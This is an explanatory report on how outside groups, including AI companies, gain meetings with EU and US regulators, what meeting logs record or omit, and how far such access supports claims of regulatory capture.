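# Who gets meetings with regulators, and what that predicts about AI rules

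## How outside groups reach rule-makers, and what counts as capture

Valdis Dombrovskis, the European commissioner in charge of simplifying EU law, had 184 meetings with outside groups in 2025, 182 of them with business. The count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, and is cited in The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), which gives civil society's share of meetings as 7.8% across the 13 commissioners covered.

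The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a log of meetings between its senior staff and the groups that lobby them, so anyone can count them. In the United States, the White House office that reviews major draft rules keeps a similar list, and federal agencies post the comments they receive on drafts. Researchers use these records to study whose views reach officials, and lately to ask whether the companies that build artificial intelligence are shaping the rules that govern them. The records are good evidence of who reached officials. They are much weaker evidence that this access changed anything, and weaker still that a change was bad for the public. People arguing about lobbying often treat these three claims as one.

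### Where outsiders can reach a rule

The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation. Its officials first publish a call for evidence, a notice of a few pages that sets out the problem and the options they are considering. Anyone can reply within four weeks. For bigger initiatives, officials also run a longer consultation with a questionnaire and assess the costs and benefits. While drafting, they meet companies, trade associations and NGOs. A group that wants an option dropped has the best chance at this stage, before officials have a text to defend.

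The draft then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each adopts its own changes, and negotiators from both bodies and the Commission settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. Lobbyists now need to reach a different set of people: the member who steers the draft through Parliament, that member's advisers, and the civil servants in capitals such as Paris or Berlin who write the national positions.

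Many EU laws leave details to be settled after they are adopted. They empower the Commission to supplement or amend their less essential parts through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, and to set out how they apply through implementing acts, on which national officials vote in committee. Further detail comes from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. For example, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". Engineers will look in the standard to find out how to measure that, and companies send their own engineers to the committees that write standards.

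In the United States, Congress passes broad statutes and leaves federal agencies to turn them into binding rules. An agency that is unsure how to regulate may start with a request for information, a published list of questions that doesn't commit it to any action. If it goes on to regulate, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final rule (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, also reviews major rules before the agency proposes them and again before they become final. During a review, OIRA staff meet outside groups that ask for a meeting. After the final rule is published, a losing party can still sue or petition the agency to reconsider.

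Tai (2019) divides the routes to a US regulator into formal channels, such as advisory committees, written comments and testimony at hearings, and informal ones, such as personal meetings and social gatherings. The public file on a rule, called a docket, holds the comments, and meeting logs list some of the personal meetings, but most social dinners leave no public record. Papers from a European Consortium for Political Research conference panel warn that access varies by organisation, institution and stage, so the overall bias cannot be judged from a single stage.

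### Why officials grant access

According to Bouwen's *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002), outside groups gain access to EU institutions by supplying information the institutions need. Bouwen calls this information "access goods" and identifies three kinds: expert knowledge of a market or technology, information about the common position of a sector across Europe, and information about the common position of a sector within one country. Each institution gives the most access to the groups that supply the kind it needs most. The Commission, which writes the first draft of legislation with a small staff, most needs expert knowledge, and large companies have most of it. Parliament has to judge a finished proposal from a European point of view, so European associations should have the most access there. National associations should have the most access to the Council, where governments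 bargain.

Bouwen (2004) tested the theory on Parliament's economic affairs committee, using 14 exploratory and 27 semi-structured interviews. Associations had far more access than individual companies or consultants, which fits a chamber whose members want common positions. Unexpectedly, national associations did about as well as European ones, so the theory gets the broad pattern right but some of the ranking wrong. It still gives a useful baseline. At least in a technical field, one would expect a Commission meeting log to be full of companies even if officials were scrupulous, while the same mix in a Parliament log would need more explaining.

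AI is among the most technical fields. In a policy brief for the Montreal AI institute Mila, von Knebel reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more, and that perhaps only people close to frontier development can anticipate new risks. The brief also warns against letting private actors alone decide what regulators know. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

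### From access to capture

Suppose an AI developer meets six times with the officials drafting a reporting rule. It asks them to exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power, and the final rule includes the exemption. The meetings are access. The match between the request and the rule counts as lobbying success, even if the officials had decided on the exemption before the first meeting. Whether this is also regulatory capture depends on facts that aren't in the meeting log or the rule.

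Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say what those facts are. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it owes three things:

1. A model of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest.
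3. Intent and action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss leave the definition of the public interest open, requiring only that an analyst commit to one model and defend it. Some people would base that model on what democratic majorities repeatedly vote for, others on the calculations of welfare economics.

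Showing that an industry benefited from a rule is the most common argument for capture, but it does not meet the requirement of intent and action. An industry can benefit because an agency drifted or made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find them. Motive is not enough evidence either, since nearly every regulated firm has one.

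Carpenter and Moss's best example of thin evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads would incline more to the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct US agency that controlled entry into air transport, the nearest thing to a demonstrated case. Even there, the evidence does not prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the outcome.

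Carpenter and Moss admit that a standard this high will leave some real capture undiagnosed, but they think over-diagnosis is the more common error. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, is more willing to infer capture from circumstances. To Shapiro, the 2010 BP oil spill suggests a clear case, because regulators failed abjectly to protect the public and the companies they regulated had considerable influence over them. Carpenter and Moss call capture plausible in the same episode but insist that this falls far short of proof.

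Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule written purely for the public would be worth 100 to society, net of its costs. If industry influence brings that down to 60, Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak, because the public has lost something but is still better off than with no rule. If influence brings it down to −10, the capture is strong, and it would be better to scrap the rule or replace both the rule and the agency. The degree depends on the harm done, so capture could be weak even if officials acted wholly on an industry's behalf, as long as the public still came out ahead. Later in the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far rarer.

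The remedy depends on the kind of capture. In George Stigler's 1971 theory, industries acquire regulation to keep competitors out, so the natural remedy is to abolish it. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture," in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, so repeal would give those firms what they wanted.

### Capture by volume

Outside groups can get much the same result without pliable officials. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, starts from the fact that in US rulemaking an agency must consider everything participants submit, and the law sets no limit on how much they submit. Because agencies have no filter like an appeal court's power to cap the length of a brief, a well-funded group has every reason to send letters, memoranda, comments, follow-up comments and petitions, all in great technical detail.

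Agency staff and any public-interest group that wants to respond have to work through all this material. As the file grows, taking part costs more and the issues get harder to explain to donors. Some groups drop out midway, leaving the agency with a lopsided record and litigation threats mostly from one side. Wagner thinks this pressure probably affects some of the choices in the final rule, but doesn't suppose that staff give in on every point. The burden builds up over the life of a rule. A single meeting is unlikely to create it, since a lobbyist with half an hour tends to get to the point.

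Wagner's argument begins with pollution and toxics rules and relies on a duty to consider comments that has no close equivalent in EU legislation. It also fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires that a firm intended the outcome. For Wagner, information capture can happen while officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant participants are not trying to manipulate anyone. A badly lopsided docket may therefore be a sign of information capture without meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition. For US AI policy, even the link to information capture is uncertain, because Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of it.

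### The channels of influence in AI policy

Companies can influence rules in ways other than meetings and comments. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of 15 channels of influence from the social-science literature, then discussed it in 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with EU think tanks and one with a British think tank. The team did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each expert the list, asked which channels mattered most at the time and invited additions. Two of the researchers then coded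 the transcripts independently.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews: experts described companies framing what the problem is, or promoting their own safety practices as the default for regulators to adopt. Advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in ten, and information management, which means selective sharing or withholding of facts, in nine. Seven interviews pointed to the social or intellectual status of industry figures and seven to influence over the media. Only one expert mentioned information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's. (Wei and colleagues use "information capture" for a wider family that also takes in agenda-setting and information management.)

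These are counts of interviews from a small convenience sample, and the interviewees had the list in front of them. The counts show what informed observers outside the companies had noticed by early 2024, but they are weak evidence of how much each channel moves policy. The study is more useful as a checklist, because it shows how much a meeting log leaves out.

| Channel | What it involves | Trace in a meeting log |
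|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Meetings, events, hearings, other direct persuasion | Good for declared meetings, poor for dinners and panels |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalling a committee, serial lawsuits | None |
| Donations and gifts; private threats | Money, favours or menaces | None |
| Revolving door | Staff moving between industry and government | Only if the log names people whose past jobs someone can check |
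| Agenda-setting | Framing the problem, supplying default standards | Faint: the subject and timing of early meetings |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts | None |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | Partial: long runs of meetings on one file |
| Group identity, relationship networks, status | Shared background, acquaintance, prestige | Repeat meetings can hint at a network |
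| Academic, media and private-regulator capture; public relations | Influence through intermediaries or the public | None, and sometimes misleading |

Meeting logs can understate an industry's share of access when companies work through intermediaries, because the logs sort visitors by type of organisation. If a company funds a research centre and the centre's director meets a commissioner, the meeting is logged as academic.

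Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring it captured while the debate continues. Their interviews also show how hard it would be to meet Carpenter and Moss's demand for a model of the public interest. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. They widely agreed on preventing harm but differed on the rest.

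They were clearer about what they feared, which was mostly regulation too weak to protect the public, or no regulation at all. Only three discussed the older concern that companies will use rules to hold back competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) raises this concern, warning that firms such as Google and Facebook will shape technology-specific rules in favour of incumbents. It argues that legislatures should therefore mostly leave AI to general law and the courts. A log showing heavy industry access would fit both predictions, weak or absent regulation and rules that favour incumbents.

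*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent types were framing public debate and evading existing law or interpreting it in disputed ways, neither of which involves a meeting. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency, though they say the study does not measure the extent of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, each instance would need further investigation before it counted as capture.

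### The case for close contact

Industry may dominate meeting logs for innocent reasons. Officials who write a rule need to know how a product works, what compliance will cost and which clauses would be unworkable, and regulated firms know these things first-hand. Firms also pay to comply, so they have more reason than most to ask for a meeting. On this view, a regulator who met companies and campaigners in equal numbers might well write worse rules. Reiss (2014) argues that calling a close relationship between industry and regulator "capture" condemns it from the start and hides its possible benefits, while another strand of scholarship encourages the same closeness as collaboration. Wei and colleagues, though concerned about capture, also consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where regulators need the expertise.

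This explanation is strong for the Commission's drafting stage, since it is close to what Bouwen's theory predicts, but it has two weaknesses. First, firms hold the facts partly because they decide what to disclose. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed to how little OpenAI had published about its GPT-4 model compared with earlier ones. Second, the people a rule would protect also have a stake in it, but a weak rule harms each of them so little that few find it worth organising. Wagner thinks the volume of technical material makes this handicap worse.

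This explanation and capture both predict that companies will fill the meeting log, so counting meetings cannot distinguish them. They do predict different changes to the rule's text. If firms mainly supply facts, their meetings should lead to corrections that a neutral engineer would also make, and a consumer group with good data should get a hearing and some changes of its own. If capture is at work, the changes should favour industry even on points where nobody disputed the facts.

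## What meeting logs record and what they leave out

Matching meetings to changes in a rule requires a list of the meetings, and every such list has gaps. A log includes only the contacts that an official or a lobbyist reported, usually because they had to. Reporting requirements differ between Brussels and Washington and have changed over time, so a longer log may reflect more lobbying or only more reporting.

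### The European Commission

The Commission's log begins on 1 December 2014, when commissioners, their private offices (called cabinets) and the directors-general who head its departments had to start publishing the date, place, organisation and topic of their bilateral meetings within two weeks, according to Agence Europe's *Decisions on increasing meetings transparency* (2014). The rule covered about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*. AALEP's *Information on Meetings Held by Members of the EC* lists the grounds for withholding an entry, which include protecting market stability and sensitive commercial information.

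Most of the officials who draft legislation rank lower than that. Until the end of 2024, a head of unit could meet the same company every week without publishing anything. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to publish meetings to all managers, down to heads of unit, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) rewrote the rules for commissioners and their cabinets. Both date from 4 December 2024 and apply from 1 January 2025. In *Who really has the EU's ear?*, Kergueno (2026) counts over 1,400 officials covered by the two decisions. Kergueno works for Transparency International EU, the anti-corruption organisation's Brussels office, which turns the EU logs into a public database called Integrity Watch EU.

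An entry now gives the date, the location, the official, the organisation and the subject. Officials must also publish minutes with the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions. They may meet only groups on the EU Transparency Register. The log has no field for how long a meeting lasted or who asked for it, and the decisions bar officials from publishing the names of an organisation's representatives. The 2014 rules allowed officials to publish names with consent, and the European Ombudsman has said that the Commission should bring back the option of asking lobbyists to disclose theirs. Without names, nobody can use the log to check whether a company sent a former employee of the department it was lobbying.

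Some contact stays off the log. Policy officers below head of unit do not have to report their meetings. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that the ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists also applies only to management. The decisions exempt spontaneous and social encounters, meetings with governments and political parties, and formal talks between employers and unions.

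A less obvious exemption covers meetings held to answer "direct and specific requests" from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. In Bouwen's theory, the Commission wants expertise from outsiders more than anything else, so this exemption could hide some of the meetings that matter most. On 6 February 2025 the Commission held a closed roundtable with 110 organisations on Omnibus I, a package that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains. According to *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), the roundtable replaced a public consultation, and the Commission relied on the exemption to avoid publishing the agenda, participants and minutes. Transparency International EU got the list of participants 17 months later, after a formal request for documents and an appeal. Twelve of the organisations weren't on the register.

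Late entries are a smaller problem, but they affect anyone who downloads the data. Officials can publish meetings retroactively, so the last few weeks of any download will tend to show fewer meetings than took place. Kergueno and colleagues, for example, analysed Commission meetings up to 1 October 2026 using data they retrieved on 7 October, before the two-week deadline for publishing the latest meetings had passed.

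### The European Parliament

Parliament began with a narrower duty. Under a January 2019 rule, quoted in Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer* (2024), members "should" publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, but only committee chairs, rapporteurs (the members who steer a draft through Parliament) and shadow rapporteurs (who follow the draft for the other political groups) had to. They could wait until the relevant vote, according to Transparency International EU's (2024) study of 28,344 meetings that members had published by June 2022. A rival group might therefore learn of a meeting when it was almost too late to respond. Members' assistants did not have to publish their meetings.

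The European Parliament tightened its rules after Qatargate, a corruption scandal that broke in December 2022 over allegations that foreign governments had paid members. All members and their assistants must now declare meetings with lobbyists and with representatives of non-EU countries. Members published over 30,000 meetings in the first year of the term that began in 2024, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term (Porche 2025, *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*).

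Compliance is uneven, and 88 members had declared no meetings when Porche wrote. Some may have met nobody, but Porche thinks it more plausible that they hadn't bothered to declare, since members who don't declare face few consequences. The rule also covers only scheduled meetings, not corridor conversations, and members can still meet unregistered groups. "Exchange of views" is one of the most common entries in the subject field, and it doesn't show whether a meeting was about the AI Act.

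### The United States

American records differ in who has to write them, which affects what they contain.

| Record | Who reports | Since | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank meeting logs | Financial regulators | 2010 | Date, outside groups, rule or topic, often a short summary | Contacts on rules outside the programme |
| OIRA meeting log | OIRA | 1993 | Date, rule under review, people present, subject | A record of what each side argued; the agency's own earlier meetings |
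| Federal Communications Commission filings on private contacts | The outside party | In its present form, 2011 | Date, people present, summary of the arguments | An official account of the conversation |
| Lobbying disclosures covering Congress | Lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists | 1995 act, quarterly since 2008 | Spending or income, issues and bills, chambers and agencies contacted | Meetings: no dates, no members or staff by name |

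The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required financial regulators to write hundreds of rules after the 2008 crisis, and several chose to publish records of their meetings with outsiders during that work. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, published a log called *External Meetings* with a column for the rulemaking concerned. That column makes the CFTC's log easier to use than the Commission's, where the subject is free text, although the CFTC filed many meetings under "General."

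OIRA keeps its log under a 1993 executive order that covers phone calls as well as meetings and requires the names of the individuals involved. Someone tracing a former official who now lobbies can therefore find that person in OIRA's log, which isn't possible with the logs in Brussels. OIRA starts logging contacts about a rule only when it begins its review, and by then the agency writing the rule may have been talking to companies for a year or more.

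The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, requires lobbyists to report their own meetings. Anyone who argues a point about a pending rule to its commissioners or staff normally has two business days to file a memo that names everyone present and summarises the arguments made. These memos show more of what was discussed than the other American records do, though the lobbyist writes the summary.

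Congress has no comparable meeting logs. A quarterly disclosure can show that an AI company spent a certain sum and lobbied the Senate on a particular bill, but not whether its lobbyists met the bill's sponsor 20 times or never.

### One meeting, three counts

Even with a complete log, the answer to "who gets the meetings?" depends on whether the researcher counts meetings, attendances or organisations. Suppose the log contains one meeting, in which an official met five firms and one NGO together. The NGO was at 100% of the meetings, but it made up 17% of the attendances and 17% of the organisations.

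On Thursday the NGO comes back alone, and now all three counts differ:

| What is counted | Total | Firms | NGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with at least one present | 2 | 1 (50%) | 2 (100%) |
| Attendances | 7 | 5 (71%) | 2 (29%) |
| Different organisations | 6 | 5 (83%) | 1 (17%) |

From the same meeting log, a campaigner could correctly report that firms made up 83% of the organisations an official met, and the official could correctly reply that an NGO attended every meeting. Counting attendances is usually the best compromise for comparing access, because it reflects both how many organisations attend each meeting and how often each one returns. However, it gives a seat at a table of 40 the same weight as an hour alone with a commissioner.

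Counting meetings gives a smaller total than counting each outside group's attendance separately. Transparency International EU (2024) counted 203 Commission meetings with seven large oil and gas companies, but the figures for the individual companies add up to 219 because some attended the same meetings. In Parliament, EU Matrix's *MEP Stakeholder Outreach Index* turned almost 54,000 declarations into over 62,000 pairs of one member and one outside group.

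Kergueno (2025) explains in *New data, more corporate access?* that Integrity Watch EU counts each Commission meeting once for every organisation that attended. If officials had logged the Omnibus roundtable, that one event could have added up to 110 meetings to the total.

### The break in the EU series

Integrity Watch EU recorded 5,813 Commission meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and 8 April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous mandate. By late April 2026 the total was 27,523, more than it recorded for the whole 2019–2024 mandate. These increases would be astonishing if they reflected a trend in lobbying.

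The new totals are higher mostly because more officials must now report their meetings. If the number required to report rose from 400 to 1,400, and all of them held meetings at the same rate as before, the log would more than triple in length without any extra meetings taking place. The new totals do show how much the old log missed.

Percentages don't solve the problem, because the officials added to the log do different work from those already in it. A small association with views on an annex may have no chance of meeting a commissioner but a fair chance of meeting the head of unit drafting it. Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of 7.8% for civil society covers only 13 commissioners in 2025, while Kergueno's figure for NGOs across the Commission is 16%. Part of the difference probably comes from which officials each count includes, and part may come from how each defines the groups.

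In 2024 the Commission also stopped sorting meetings by topic, so anyone counting meetings on AI now has to search the subject lines for keywords and will miss meetings whose subject lines are vague. The register has grown as well, because more groups now need to be on it to get a meeting. In 2025, 4,112 organisations joined, compared with only hundreds in most earlier years. A researcher who compares a group's share of meetings with its share of the register is therefore using a different baseline than in earlier years.

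A fair comparison across the break would include only commissioners, cabinets and directors-general. It should also count December 2024 under the old rules, because the new Commission took office a month before the new ones applied. Parliament's series also has a break. Members logged 63,518 meetings in less than two years of the current term, compared with 64,151 in all of the last one, and Kergueno attributes the higher rate to the rule change.

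### Whose name goes in the log

The register holds each organisation's category, budget and head office, and the logs hold the meetings. To calculate the share of meetings that went to trade associations, for example, a researcher has to join the two by name. This mostly works for the Commission. In Parliament, members or their assistants had typed in the name by hand for about half of the meetings Porche looked at. Transparency International EU appears under its registered name, "Transparency International liaison office to the EU," and also as "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe." Software that matches exact names will count these as three organisations, two of them unregistered. Researchers can correct such names by hand, but this is slow for tens of thousands of entries. If the names are left uncorrected, a group that members often misname will seem to have had fewer meetings than it did.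 Software that accepts near matches helps, but it may merge different groups with similar names.

American logs also identify attendees inconsistently. The Federal Reserve's *Communications with the Public* has four entries for JPMorgan Chase on 15 December 2023, under three versions of the bank's name. Other entries give only descriptions, such as "Large U.S. Banking Organizations," so a reader has to open the attached file to see who came.

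Even when a log names an organisation correctly, it may not show whom the organisation speaks for. On 14 November 2023 the Federal Reserve logged separate meetings with "Small Business Owners," "Goldman Sachs 10,000 Small Businesses" and "10,000 Small Businesses Voices National Leadership Council." Goldman Sachs runs the 10,000 Small Businesses programme, although the council's name sounds like that of a grassroots group. The council's members may well be independent business owners with their own views, so two careful coders could disagree about whether to count its meeting under small business or banking.

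Trade associations make this problem much larger. Transparency International EU counted more than 1,000 Commission meetings for the same seven oil and gas companies when it included the organisations they belong to. That total surely overstates the companies' own access, since an association with many members doesn't attend every meeting on behalf of one of them. The narrower count of 203 is too low, because companies join associations partly so that the associations will lobby for them.

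Meeting logs can also omit the clients of consultancies and law firms. One CFTC entry on a rule about definitions lists six organisations. Two are law firms, and the entry names the client of only one. Entries for Amazon's meetings with members of the European Parliament leave it unclear who attended. Parliament had revoked the access badges of the company's 14 Brussels representatives, but Euronews (2025) found 19 Amazon meetings listed as taking place on Parliament's premises. Consultants may have gone in Amazon's place, or members may have mistakenly listed online meetings as in-person. Parliament also pointed out that the representatives could still apply for visitor passes.

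Organisations choose their own category on the register, and think tanks have a separate one, whoever funds them. When Kergueno looked at Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's meetings in April 2025, von der Leyen had published three. Only one was with a self-described NGO, the World Economic Forum, which is best known for gathering business leaders at Davos.

### Visits that match no declared meeting

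Researchers need a second source to see what a meeting log misses. Reclaim Finance, a French campaign group, compared records of lobbyists entering the European Parliament with the meetings that members had declared. Its first study covered 16 weeks in late 2025, during which lobbyists from 2,553 organisations entered 22,158 times. The Good Lobby reports that over 60% of visits by fossil fuel lobbyists matched no declared meeting.

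The group has since extended the work to a full year. *62,684 entries a year* (Manickawasagar, 2026) reports that lobbyists entered 62,684 times between August 2025 and July 2026, and that almost two thirds of fossil fuel lobbyists' visits had no clear reason. The proportion was similar over the longer period, so the first result is unlikely to have been a quirk of one busy autumn.

The Good Lobby takes the finding as a sign that much of the influence in Brussels happens outside the transparency rules. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations for an unmatched visit. The lobbyist may have met a member who didn't declare it, or an adviser to a political group, who has no duty to declare anything. Both are the kind of contact that worries campaigners. But the cause may also be a clerical failure, where a member logged the meeting under a name that nobody could match. Or the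 lobbyist may have gone to a public hearing and spoken to no one, which is harmless. Entry records don't show which of these happened, and they don't cover conversations held online or in a nearby restaurant.

Parliament's log misses a lot of contact, but on Manickawasagar's figures it doesn't obviously make the overall balance look fairer than it is. Private interests account for at least 62% of visits and 67% of declared meetings with members. If companies did far more of their lobbying off the record than NGOs, their share of visits should be larger than their share of meetings. Fossil fuel companies may still be an exception, and a visit is a crude measure of contact.

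### What a log can establish

A log entry is good evidence that a meeting took place on a given date and on roughly the stated subject. That can settle some disputes, such as whether a company met officials before or after they changed a draft. The evidence of what people said is weaker, because only one party to the meeting writes each account. Commission officials write the minutes of their own meetings, and lobbyists write the memos to the Federal Communications Commission.

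None of these logs lists the requests that officials turned down. An NGO with no Commission meetings may have been refused five times or may never have asked, and the two problems would need different remedies. OIRA's log is easier to interpret because the office's long-standing practice is to accept requests for meetings on rules under review, so a group missing from the log probably didn't ask.

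The effect of a meeting is even harder to establish. Kergueno and colleagues note that ExxonMobil met Commissioner Dombrovskis the day before the Omnibus roundtable. The company later claimed that the EU's law on supply-chain checks had been "modified because of our advocacy." The meeting is on record, but the claim comes from a company with reasons to present its lobbying as money well spent. Testing it would mean comparing what ExxonMobil asked for with each successive draft.

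## Who gets meetings with EU officials, and why

European Commission officials logged 27,523 meetings with outside groups between December 2024 and 27 April 2026. NGOs took part in 16% of them, a share that Kergueno says has stayed constant since the current Commission took office. The EU Transparency Register lists 17,269 organisations, and 500 of them, about 3%, account for 47% of the meetings. Those 500 averaged roughly 26 meetings each over the 17 months, while the rest averaged less than one. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represent corporate interests.

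The best-connected NGOs get nearly as many meetings as the best-connected business lobbies, but only three NGOs made the top 20. Trindade Pereira's *Who has the Commission had meetings with* lists the leaders for the first four months. European farmers had 34 meetings, while the car makers' association and the employers' federation BusinessEurope had 29 each. The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, had 28 and the European Environmental Bureau had 25.

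Kergueno gives no figure for academic and research institutions, but their share of the 2025 meetings must have been well below 17%. Companies, trade associations and NGOs made up about 83% of the meetings, and universities and research institutes shared the rest with trade unions, think tanks, public authorities and religious organisations. Matching the meeting log to the register's categories would give their actual share.

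### Meetings compared with numbers

NGOs make up 27% of the organisations on the register but have had 16% of the meetings. The representation ratio divides a group's share of meetings by its share of registered organisations, which for NGOs gives 16 ÷ 27, or about 0.59. This means NGOs have had about 59% of the meetings they would have had if officials had spread meetings evenly across the register.

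The latest Commission-wide figures on business's share of meetings are a year older. By early April 2025, companies had nearly 37% of meetings and trade associations almost 30%, about 67% together.

| Group | Share of meetings | Share of register, April 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGOs | 16% (to April 2026) | 27% | 0.59 |
| Business | about 67% (to April 2025) | 47% | 1.43 |
| Everyone else | about 17% (to April 2025) | 26% | 0.65 |

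Per registered organisation, then, business had about 2.4 times as many meetings as NGOs.

The difference in dates makes the exact figure of 1.43 uncertain, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the ratio being above 1. The register held nearly 13,000 organisations in April 2025 and has grown by about a third since, so the mix of organisations may have changed. For the business ratio to have been 1 in April 2025, businesses would have had to make up 67% of the register, or about 8,700 organisations. A year later there were about 8,100, so the number of registered businesses would have had to fall while thousands of new organisations were joining, which is hard to believe.

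A bigger problem is that the register counts a multinational with 20 lobbyists and a charity with one part-timer as one organisation each. Many registered groups also never try to meet the Commission, because they lobby Parliament or national governments instead. If a thousand small firms registered and never asked for a meeting, the business ratio would drop even though officials were behaving the same way.

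Not everyone accepts the register as the standard of fairness, either. Kergueno (2022), in *Who has been lobbying the European Commission?*, wrote that Transparency International EU has often called on policymakers to meet roughly equal numbers of commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission is much further from that standard than from one proportional to the register. An official who thinks companies have more of the relevant facts would reject both standards.

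### Which officials meet whom

Companies might get meetings with some kinds of official more easily than with others. *Lobbying the executive branch* (Albareda, Saz-Carranza and colleagues, 2022) covers the 3,359 business groups and NGOs that had at least one logged Commission meeting between November 2014 and February 2021. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate a group's chance of meeting each of three kinds of official: commissioners, the political advisers in their cabinets, and directors-general. The model accounts for a group's resources, range of interests and years on the register, and for whether it worked on EU-level issues, had a head office in Belgium or had sat on a Commission expert group.

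| Official | Chance of at least one meeting: NGOs | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Director-general | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| Cabinet adviser | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| Commissioner | 55.4% | 55.8% |

The gaps for directors-general and advisers are statistically significant, but the gap for commissioners isn't. Albareda and colleagues had expected advisers to treat the two sides equally and commissioners to favour NGOs, so two of their three predictions failed.

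Albareda and colleagues base their explanation on Bouwen's idea that groups trade information for access. Civil servants need technical knowledge to write rules, and companies have it. Commissioners are in the public eye and want to look even-handed, while NGOs want the publicity of meeting someone prominent. Advisers attract less attention, which suits companies that prefer to lobby quietly. Albareda and colleagues also suggest that commissioners may use their advisers to give business this quieter access while keeping their own diaries balanced.

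The finding about commissioners applies only to groups that had already met somebody at the Commission. Across all 10,243 registered groups in the data, business had the advantage at every level, including commissioners. The study also records only whether a group met a commissioner at all, so one meeting counts the same as fifty. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had met companies 84 times and NGOs 17 times by July 2022, according to Kergueno. A commissioner with a similar record could still look balanced in the regression if enough different NGOs got one meeting each.

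More recent figures only partly fit the pattern. EUmatrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025) covers the first four months of the current Commission and scores organisations by the rank of the officials they met, from five points for a commissioner down to one for a head of unit. NGOs such as WWF and BEUC stood out among the groups that met commissioners and cabinets. Farm, steel and financial interests were prominent among those that met civil servants, which is roughly what Albareda and colleagues would predict. In digital policy, though, big companies such as Amazon and Google went to the cabinets while their trade association DigitalEurope dealt more with the departments, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were mainly supplying technical detail.

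The overall shares fit less well with the idea that the bias towards business grows stronger further down the hierarchy. NGOs had 16% of cabinet meetings in 2025, and they have the same share of the whole log, which now includes lower-ranking managers. If the bias were stronger among those managers, adding them should have lowered the NGO share. Corporate Europe Observatory puts civil society's share of commissioners' meetings at 7.8%. It may define civil society differently, but its figure does not support the idea that commissioners are still the neutral ones.

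### What gets a group more meetings

In *Firm Lobbying in the European Union*, Wiedemann matched company data to Commission meetings and found that larger, more profitable and more valuable companies lobby more. In Albareda and colleagues' models, groups with more resources were also more likely to meet all three kinds of official.

Knowing how politics works also seems to help firms get meetings. *Corporate political strategies in Europe* (Alves, 2019) combined data on firms' characteristics with the meeting logs and used negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which a few cases have very high totals. Firms with more political knowledge had more access to the Commission. Alves treats this knowledge as a resource, like a patent or a brand, that may give a firm a lasting advantage over competitors. Because the sample contains only firms, the study can help explain why one chemical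 company gets more meetings than another, but not why chemical companies get more than environmental groups.

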